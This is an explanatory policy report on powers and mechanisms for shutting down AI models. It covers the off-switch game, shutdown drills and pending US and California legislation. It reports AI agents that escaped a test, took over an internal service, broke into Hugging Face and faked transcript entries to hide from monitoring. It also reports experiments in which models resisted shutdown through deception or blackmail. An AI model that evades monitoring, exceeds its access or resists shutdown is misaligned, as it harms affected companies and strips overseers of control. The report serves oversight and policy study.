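Every response that depends on the developer fails once someone else has the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Stolen weights create the same problem, and the developer may not know about the theft. A leaked model can also force the shutdown of a model that its developer still controls. In another of the paper's scenarios, people use a leaked model to devise attacks that defeat the filters on a different company's more capable model, and that company has to withdraw its product.

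Governments can limit this problem much more easily before release than afterwards. Barnett and colleagues rate limits on open release as ready for use and protection of weights against theft as needing significant effort. They give low readiness ratings to two more ambitious ideas, models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. However, limits on open release can also hinder people responding to an attack. Hugging Face's staff turned to an open-weight model in July because commercial ones refused to analyse the attack.

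A data centre's ordinary backup system may treat a deliberate shutdown as a failure and start the model elsewhere, so the operator also has to disable automatic recovery. The operator still has to keep at least one secure copy, because without one it could not investigate the model or restart it.

The hardest case is a system that has copied itself to computers around the world. Responders might trace it through its network addresses. Barnett and colleagues think shutting it down would be fairly simple if it had reached only a few data centres. If it were running on many personal computers, finding every copy could be effectively impossible. Cloud companies, banks and online job platforms could slow its spread by requiring customers to prove they are human.

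In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), of the research organisation RAND, examined what the United States could do alone as a last resort. One option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centres might well survive while power grids failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack. Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet and sending out specialised AI to hunt the rogue system, and concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. Early action is therefore much more valuable,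 because a system that could be shut down routinely while it is in one data centre may be impossible to shut down a few days later.

### Services that depend on a model

Shutting down an AI system can itself do harm. If a hospital uses a model to sort emergency calls, people could die if the model is suddenly withdrawn, and officials who fear this could delay shutting it down. Dependence on a system therefore weakens the power to shut it down, well before anyone uses that power.

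The main remedy is a fallback that the customer arranges in advance. O'Brien and colleagues list several: an exemption for essential users, an older model, conventional software, or people who take over by hand. They recommend that contracts require such plans and that developers contact safety-critical customers first. Customers also need to know where they depend on AI. Security executives quoted by ITPro advise companies to list the models in their important processes and avoid relying on one supplier. Small companies are the most exposed because they tend to depend on the same few frontier models.

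Each kind of fallback has its own weakness. An exemption keeps the dangerous model running for some customers, whose accounts become the most valuable to hack. An older model from the same developer may share the fault, in which case the developer has to withdraw it too. Software from another supplier avoids that problem, but many customers might switch to it at once and overload it. Manual work is the most independent option, but it requires staff who still know how to do the job. Where even a short failure would be disastrous, as in a decision to launch nuclear weapons, O'Brien and colleagues suggest it may be safer to limit the role of AI in the first place.

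### Attacks on the shutdown mechanism

A mechanism that can stop a widely used model is an attractive target. Hackers could take control of it and disable thousands of businesses at once, or block it so that it fails in an emergency. An insider or a government could also use it against a company they disliked.

An attacker can also shut a system down without breaking in, by setting off an automatic trigger. In the scenario with the 3% limit on complaints, a competitor with enough fake accounts could have shut the service down by filing complaints. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring evidence from more than one source before a severe response, and by keeping automatic shutdowns brief unless a person confirms them.

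AI agents also threaten the shutdown mechanism. Agents at OpenAI could read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, so a developer should assume that capable agents will look in the same places for access to the shutdown controls. The controls should run on separate machines, with passwords that no system under test can reach. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown would guard against misuse, but it would also slow the response and give attackers two people to impersonate or obstruct. A sensible compromise is to let one person order a short pause and require a second to extend it.

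### The off-switch game

An AI system with a fixed goal may have a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it cannot achieve the goal while switched off. Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, has given the example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it has been switched off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI system would leave its off switch enabled. In the game, the system can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. It is meant to do what is best for the human but has incomplete information about what that is.

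Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who knows which case applies will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The system does best by deferring, because the human's decision gives it information that it lacks.

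Human error reduces this advantage. If the human makes the wrong choice with the same probability *e* whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. At an error rate of 10%, the value is 4.6. Above about 43%, it is negative, and the system does better to switch itself off.

Overconfidence is more dangerous. The next table shows what happens if the true probability that the action is good is still 60% but the system estimates a higher one.

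| System's estimate that the action is good | Estimated value of acting at once | Estimated value of deferring to a human who never errs | Human error rate above which the system stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% (it switches itself off) |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% (it acts without asking) |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% (it acts without asking) |

With an estimate of 90% and a human who errs a fifth of the time, the system values acting at 7 and deferring at 6.8, so it bypasses the human, even though acting is actually worth −2 and deferring 3.2. A system that is completely certain will bypass any human who ever makes a mistake. Bypassing the human can be reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone.

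The paper treats human error more gently than this fixed rate does, because its human errs less often when more is at stake. It also assumes that the system's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the next best option is then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and E[π′] measures how strongly that probability rises with the action's true value. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the system's best guess. Deferring is more valuable when the system is uncertain and the human can tell good actions from bad, and less valuable when the system estimates that the action is very good or very bad and the human is likely to overrule that estimate.

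Later work relaxed the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out what the system would choose for any pattern of beliefs and human errors. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon considered humans of limited rationality and again found that a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

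Making a system as uncertain as possible would leave it of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the system can choose from, which is a problem for general-purpose agents. Their game also covers only one decision, with the human as the only source of information. If the system could get the information it needed elsewhere, it might disable the off switch, get that information, and then decide for itself.

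The game's largest assumption is that the system is trying to serve the human, which developers do not know how to guarantee. In experiments, some AI models have resisted shutdown, in some cases through deception or blackmail. The game is therefore best read as a goal for designers, and a shutdown mechanism should work even if the system does not cooperate.

### What a drill would have to show

Companies can claim to be able to shut down an AI system without ever having done so under pressure. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and it recommends regular exercises.

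A useful drill would start with an ambiguous alert, because OpenAI's response failed at that stage in June. The company conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Examiners should therefore separately time how long staff take to understand the alert, decide how to respond, and stop the last agent. They should hold some drills at night, when senior managers can't be reached.

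The drill should also test whether everything has stopped. Beforehand, examiners could hide harmless test agents in the company's systems and give them spare accounts and scheduled scripts. They would then count how many agents are still active an hour after the shutdown. They should also check that backup systems have not restarted the model and that old passwords no longer work. In a harder version, a team of friendly hackers would start with control of an administrator's account and try to block the shutdown.

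Some drills need to begin outside the company. In a RAND crisis exercise, participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a central need was to establish who was responsible. Hugging Face had the same problem in July. A drill could give the victim's staff only the evidence on their own servers and measure how long they take to reach somebody who can stop the system.

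Services that depend on the model also have to take part in the shutdown drill. A hospital, for example, should switch to its fallback and work with it for a full shift, because a fallback that works for ten minutes may fail after eight hours. The developer should then restore the model from a copy it knows is clean, test it and readmit users in stages. A simulation can cover much of this at little cost, but at some point the developer has to cut off real customers who have agreed to it, because a simulation will miss dependencies that nobody has listed.

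## Shutdown bills in the US Congress

Members of Congress proposed several shutdown mandates in 2026, but none had become law by early December. The proposals differ mainly in who would decide to stop a system and whether they could act before harm occurred.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, describes the process in the most detail. The text on Representative Lieu's website (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) has a print date of July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the July attack. The drafters therefore probably wrote the bill's definitions without knowing about the attack, which its sponsors now cite in support of it.

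### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The bill would give the new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA. It would apply only to large AI systems and to companies that earn a lot from them.

A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. The threshold is based on market prices rather than the developer's actual costs, so owning cheap chips would not help a developer stay below it. As cloud prices fall, developers will be able to build larger models before they reach the threshold.

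A "covered entity" operates the technology, or a system that incorporates it, and makes the technology available to third parties through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. It must also have earned, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill could therefore cover a company that builds a successful product on another developer's model, but it might not cover a developer that only publishes open weights, because that developer hosts nothing. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

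The bill does not make clear whether the revenue condition applies to each model separately or to all of a company's covered technology together. If it applies to each model, a model that goes on sale in March 2027 will have earned nothing in 2026, so its developer would owe no duties for it until 2028 and may well have replaced it by then. If it applies to all the technology together, the largest developers are covered from the start, which fits the bill's purpose better.

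CISA could settle it by regulation. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after, considering the burden on small businesses, national security and how developers make their weights available. The dollar figures could therefore change.

### Required capabilities and incident reports

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to require every covered entity to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, end all user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Either the Secretary or the company could identify accounts for suspension, and a risk that a user will break the company's terms of service would be enough to identify one. But the bill does not let the Secretary order a suspension on that ground alone.

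Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes a bill that would require developers of AI systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". However, the bill's list of requirements does not include throttling, or slowing a system down. The Secretary only has to consider requiring it, as part of a graduated framework similar to the one O'Brien and colleagues proposed. That framework could also include disabling one capability of a system, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The list of requirements does not mention halting a training run.

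The Secretary would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system within 180 days, so companies might need the capability three months before they had official guidance on it. The bill requires no drills. CISA could investigate and demand documents, but its duty to verify that a shutdown had worked would apply only after it ordered one.

A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. That is enough time to write a careful account, but it is slow for an emergency. The compromise of Hugging Face, for example, lasted three days.

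### What could trigger an order

The Secretary could issue a shutdown order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds, all of which must take place outside testing:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down the system.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
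- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The bill's examples of a loss-of-control scenario are a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, altering its own safety restrictions, subverting a monitoring mechanism, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The general definition is very broad. It does not require that the operator be unable to correct the system, which is what loss of control usually means. An agent that reorganises a customer's files when it was only supposed to read them could qualify. The main protection against overreaction is the requirement that the government's response be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

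### From the order to the courts

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement or a judge's approval. The order could demand any of the four required capabilities or another proportionate step.

The company would then have to preserve the model weights and records of the system's operation, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would verify this through an audit, an on-site inspection or another forensic method. The Secretary would also have to report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline.

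A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would remain in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and if the Secretary did not answer, the request would fail automatically. So a company could spend a week with its main product switched off before learning the result. It would also have 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it.

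The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting a system. A company could remove the cause of an incident in a week and still have to wait for the Secretary to withdraw the order or for the court to overturn it.

### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu's office claims the bill deals with the problems the July attack caused. This is doubtful for several reasons, although on some points the text favours the government more than it first appears to.

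The most obvious difficulty is the exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to test it. OpenAI's agents were taking a security test when they attacked, so the company could argue that everything they did was part of structured testing. The government could reply that Hugging Face's production servers were not part of any test. The bill also defines red-teaming as structured testing in a "controlled environment", and the agents had escaped from theirs. But this definition also helps OpenAI, because if red-teaming is the controlled kind of structured testing, "other structured testing" presumably includes less controlled kinds.

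The government seems to have the stronger argument about what the agents did on another company's servers. Its argument is much weaker for the agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's internal services during the tests in early July. A report about that takeover might have helped prevent the attack, but the exclusion most plausibly covers this kind of incident. The notes that agents left for one another in May are different because they came from training runs, which are arguably not tests.

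CISA could not fix this problem by regulation, because the bill directs the Secretary to update the definitions of the companies and the technology, but not the definition of an incident.

It is also uncertain whether the bill covers unreleased models, such as the one behind most of the attack. Broadband Breakfast describes covered systems as those that a company offers to third parties. But the bill includes that condition only in its definition of a covered entity. It defines a covered technology solely by the cost of computing power.

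The government could therefore argue that OpenAI is a covered entity because of the models it sells, and that its duties then extend to every sufficiently large model it runs. OpenAI could answer that the bill covers companies that make "such technology" available, so it owes duties only for the models it makes available. The government could more easily apply the bill to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that took part in the attack, but an order against that model alone would have cut off OpenAI's customers while most of the attack continued.

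If the bill did apply, the attack would probably count as a loss-of-control scenario, since OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face. The company could argue, as Adam Thierer does, that the system did what its developer told it to do, because the agents were trying to score well on a test. But this defence is harder to make because the bill's examples include subverting a monitoring mechanism and altering safety restrictions. The agents' faked transcript entries might also count as concealment, if OpenAI's monitoring relied on those transcripts.

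The remaining difficulty is timing, because the government can give an order only after an incident has occurred. A minor incident could still justify an order that prevents a major one, since only one of the four kinds of incident requires deaths or damage. But the government would first have to know about the minor incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20, so a report due within 15 days could have arrived as late as August 4. Even if the 15 days had started with the alert of June 27, the deadline would have been July 12, the second day of the compromise.

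The bill might have been more useful after the attack, because CISA could then have demanded documents and sworn testimony on OpenAI's safeguards and its internal investigation. The outside investigators did not assess either of these.

Lieu's office also cites the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, when the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". That example matches the bill's terms even less closely. The government acted because of a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, but the bill does not count the possibility that people will misuse a model as a covered incident. Homeland Security could not have issued an order under the bill unless the models had also concealed something or pursued goals of their own.

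### Fines and the incentive to comply

The government could fine a company up to $2 million a day for a violation, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. It would first have to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing. Good-faith efforts and voluntary disclosure would weigh in the company's favour, and a trivial violation or a technical defect would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days.

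These fines are small for the largest developers. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. OpenAI has not confirmed the figure. If it is right, the company takes in about $190 million a day, and the maximum daily fine for defying an order is about 10.5% of that. Defying an order for a whole year would cost at most $7.3 billion.

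The fine alone would make compliance worthwhile only if the shutdown cost the company less than $20 million a day. A shutdown costs less than the lost sales, because a model that is switched off uses no computing power. If a model brings in $60 million a day and costs $30 million a day to run, shutting it down would cost the company $30 million a day, and paying the fine would be $10 million a day cheaper. By contrast, a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue condition earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, and the maximum fine is nearly 15 times that. The bill therefore threatens the smallest covered companies most, although the largest ones probably run the most capable systems.

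Violations could lead to court orders as well as fines. The Secretary could refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court for a binding order, and executives who defied the order could be held in contempt. A fine that rose with revenue would still deter violations better, because it would not require a second round of legal proceedings.

### Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act

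Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a much simpler rule that would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company would decide when to use the switch. According to The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’*, the mechanism could slow agents down as well as halt them.

On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul thought the mandate too open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy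 rejected the idea as a further delay.

Clear thresholds like those in H.R. 9917 would answer most of Paul's objection, but they would not fix the bill's larger weakness. It gives companies a tool like the one OpenAI had and did not use in June, but it gives no one else the power to make them use it.

### The Frontier Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act, H.R. 9925, on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. The Frontier Act would create a general system of oversight for frontier models, including an emergency power. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

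The bill covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Covered developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a government licence, to examine their safety practices continuously.

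An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of order. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, after which the company could go to court.

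This power could be used earlier than Homeland Security's under H.R. 9917, since it doesn't require an incident to have occurred, and it clearly covers unreleased models. But the danger must be much greater. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be helping someone to develop or release a weapon, committing a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The July agents carried out a cyberattack in which they stole data and test clues, but it would have been hard to show that they were about to cause harm on that scale.

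The bill's reporting duty fits the attack better than its emergency power does. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control of a frontier model. It exempts tests meant to provoke deception, but only for incidents in which a model deceives its developer. OpenAI would therefore have found it much harder to argue that a break-in during a security test was exempt.

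The two bills could also conflict if both passed. The Frontier Act would make Commerce's power the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Homeland Security could argue that its own orders respond to past incidents, not imminent risks. That distinction would be hard to maintain during an attack, when a dispute over which department was in charge would do the most harm.

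The fine for violating a Commerce order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, half the maximum in H.R. 9917. However, deliberate violations would be crimes, which might worry an executive more than a fine the company pays.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's proposal

A third approach emerged in the Senate in September from talks between the majority leader, John Thune, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court.

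Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. It was unclear what would count as reasonable, and the senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have. Blocking a release is also different from stopping a running system, and would not have prevented the July attack, which came mainly from an internal model. An auditor with access to internal systems might have noticed the warning signs.

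Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which only a federal court in Washington, D.C., could suspend a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which cites Politico, reports that the trigger would be similar to the Frontier Act's: a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries. Even after finding such a danger, Commerce would have to ask the court to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could step in. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this limit after the government's June order.

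Members of Congress have also proposed a Stop Rogue AI Act. The most far-reaching bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review system exists, and let a new department order companies to disconnect or disable dangerous systems (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*; Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*).

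### The White House accord

President Trump prefers voluntary commitments. On September 14 he said that existing powers were adequate for regulating and prosecuting technology companies, which Reuters took as an indication that he would not sign a bill with new rules. On September 29 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

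*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes an accord in which companies commit to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force. In October he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. H.R. 9917 would require Homeland Security to consult two offices, including Clayton's, before ordering a shutdown.

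The accord took effect without a vote in Congress, and outside auditors could give companies some of the scrutiny that OpenAI lacked in June. But it gives no one the power to order a shutdown. If an auditor warned that a system was dangerous and the company disagreed, the company could legally keep it running. The accord also depends on its signatories' continued goodwill, which is least certain when a shutdown would be expensive.

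### Status in December 2026

| Proposal | Who could stop a system | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Whenever it chooses | Blocked from fast passage on September 16 |
| Frontier Act (H.R. 9925) | The Secretary of Commerce | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | In two House committees, with Trahan rewriting it |
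| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | The government, subject to a court challenge | Before release | Under negotiation in mid-September |
| Sanders-Casar ban (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | When it considers a system dangerous | In committee |
| White House accord | The company | Whenever it chooses | Signed on September 29, with no legal force |

Lieu wants the House to pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on January 3. Bills that have not become law by then lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

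The election improved the bill's chances in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the next House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. House Democrats have elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, will help lead a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety. Thune will lose control of the Senate's agenda, and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee.

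The Frontier Act may change substantially. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that an outline Trahan published on November 19 would let states keep stricter rules. According to Lau and colleagues, her revision would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

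Losing Republican support would hurt a shutdown bill's chances of becoming law, because Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. With every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in mandatory kill switches in both parties, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under a divided government.

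## Other government powers to stop an AI model

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, may adopt a shutdown law before the US Congress does. The European Commission can already demand that a developer withdraw a model from the EU market. In June 2026, the US government used an export rule to take two models out of use worldwide, although Congress had passed no shutdown law.

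### California's first attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the bill's digest on LegiPlex, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model. The final text covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. A full shutdown meant ending the model's training and the operation of every copy and modified version under the developer's control, so the duty did not extend to open-weight copies on other people's computers. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer.

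AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists other duties, including annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours. The bill did not give any official emergency power to order a shutdown, although the state's attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the rules.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* reports that he called it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public". According to an analysis by the California Assembly, he accepted that the risks were real. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of their use, while a small specialised model might be just as dangerous.

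That is a reasonable objection to requiring costly tests for harmless uses, but it is a weaker objection to requiring a shutdown capability, which disrupts nobody until somebody uses it. A rule based on use also might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was only testing its agents when they broke out.

In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, but it does not let the state stop a model. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), developers have to report only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. On that reading, OpenAI would not have had to report the July attack.

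Newsom returned to the vetoed measures after the attack. His executive order of September 18, 2026, gave two state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes in the law. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that he asked whether the state could feasibly require a kill switch and have independent testers keep verifying that it worked. The order does not require a kill switch.

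*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by California's Government Operations Agency, recommended requiring companies to be able to shut down their models and giving the state the power to order a shutdown. The agency consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University.

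### How California's emergency power would work

State officials could order a model to stop if they had strong evidence that a catastrophe was about to happen or that people were in serious danger of losing control of the system, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an account by Anadolu Agency. Neither ground requires harm to have occurred. The second would have fit the July attack better, because officials would not have had to show that mass deaths or a billion dollars in damage were imminent.

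The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* that the developer would have to act first. California would step in only in exceptional cases, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, when the company could not or would not contain the danger. Companies would prepare for such cases with their cloud providers, and their plans would have to cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access.

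This makes sense, since the company knows its own systems and can act within minutes. But officials would have to judge whether the company had dealt with the problem. On July 5 OpenAI took its compromised internal service offline and tightened the controls. It could then have told the state in good faith that it had contained its agents, but three days later they began building a new message board.

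An order would take effect immediately and remain in force during judicial review, unless the developer persuaded a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, with a full shutdown as the last resort. If one agent were attacking a bank, for example, they might first have the developer halt that agent and block the account behind it.

Officials would have to choose the measure early, when they knew least about the danger. An order that halted only the 700 or so agents that took part in the July attack would have left about 500 others running with access to the same messages.

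The state would also have to lift an order once the imminent danger had passed. This would be better for developers than the AI Kill Switch Act, which has no such rule. However, a model that is switched off may pose no imminent danger, so a developer could argue that every successful shutdown should end at once. Legislators could avoid this by basing the test on whether the danger would return if the model restarted.

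After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate what had happened, identify lessons and update the state's safety guidance. This would help officials learn from their own mistakes as well as the developer's. But the office would have this duty only after an order, so the state might learn nothing from cases where a company stopped its own model in time.

### Faster reports

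California's proposed reporting deadlines may matter as much as the emergency power. A company would have 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days, to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if the incident involved an imminent catastrophic risk. The state would also widen the range of incidents that companies must report.

OpenAI discovered the agents' takeover of its internal service on July 5. If this rule had been in force then and had covered the takeover, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 7, four days before the compromise of Hugging Face began. Under a 15-day deadline, it would have been due on July 20, a week after the compromise ended.

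Notifying the state on July 7 might not have led to a shutdown, because OpenAI's leaders did not yet know that the agents were communicating with one another. To find out, officials would have needed to ask the right questions or send someone who could examine the records. The report recommends licensed auditors partly for this kind of work.

### Drills and licensed auditors

Developers of large AI systems would have to show that they could shut their models down in an emergency. According to Al Bayan, independent specialists would regularly test the shutdown procedures and check whether a model could resist them or copy parts of itself to other servers. The report acknowledges that it would be difficult to disable a model already running on someone else's servers, so a developer could pass every test and still be unable to stop a copy running there.

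California's licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations, would turn the state's standards into practical tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators unredacted findings. This would go further than METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which lets the company require some redactions in what METR publishes.

An auditor may still hesitate to upset a company that pays it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. The state could also revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or technical skill. Assignment seems the more important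 safeguard, because an auditor could then criticise a developer without fearing that the developer would hire a more lenient one next year.

These auditors do not yet exist in the form the report describes. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September, sets up the licensing framework, and his order requires the agency to publish application criteria by May 1, 2027. AB 1405 created a separate register of AI auditors, and the agency must finish key work on it by December 1, 2027. If legislators passed a shutdown law in early 2027, they might have to delay the independent drills or let someone else run them at first.

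The report also recommends letting the state cap the use of AI to design more capable AI with little human input, and requiring developers to disclose how much compute they devote to automating their own research. Such a cap might prevent a dangerous model from being built, but officials would have to decide how much automation is too much. Under the emergency power, they would at least be judging a system they could examine.

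### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic opposed a mandatory kill switch in an October 15 letter to Newsom, according to UA.News' *Anthropic proposes court blocks for risky AI models*. It argued that more targeted measures, such as shutting down one agent or ending one customer's access, would work better than a device that stops a whole system. Under its proposal, officials could ask a court to block a model's release if tests showed that the model posed a serious risk to society.

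The least-restrictive-measure rule partly answers this objection, because officials would have to consider the targeted measures first. But targeted measures fail when the developer does not know which agents or customers are responsible, and it then needs the full shutdown. Anthropic faced a similar problem in June, when it disabled two models for everybody because it could not identify foreign users quickly enough.

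A court could protect companies from a mistaken or politically motivated order, but going to court would take time, and a judge would need technical evidence that might not exist on the first day of an emergency. Like the Senate draft, a power to block releases would not cover models used only inside a company. After the November report was published, Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed its contribution to the debate on independent evaluation. Cuéllar had earlier helped lead the expert group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047.

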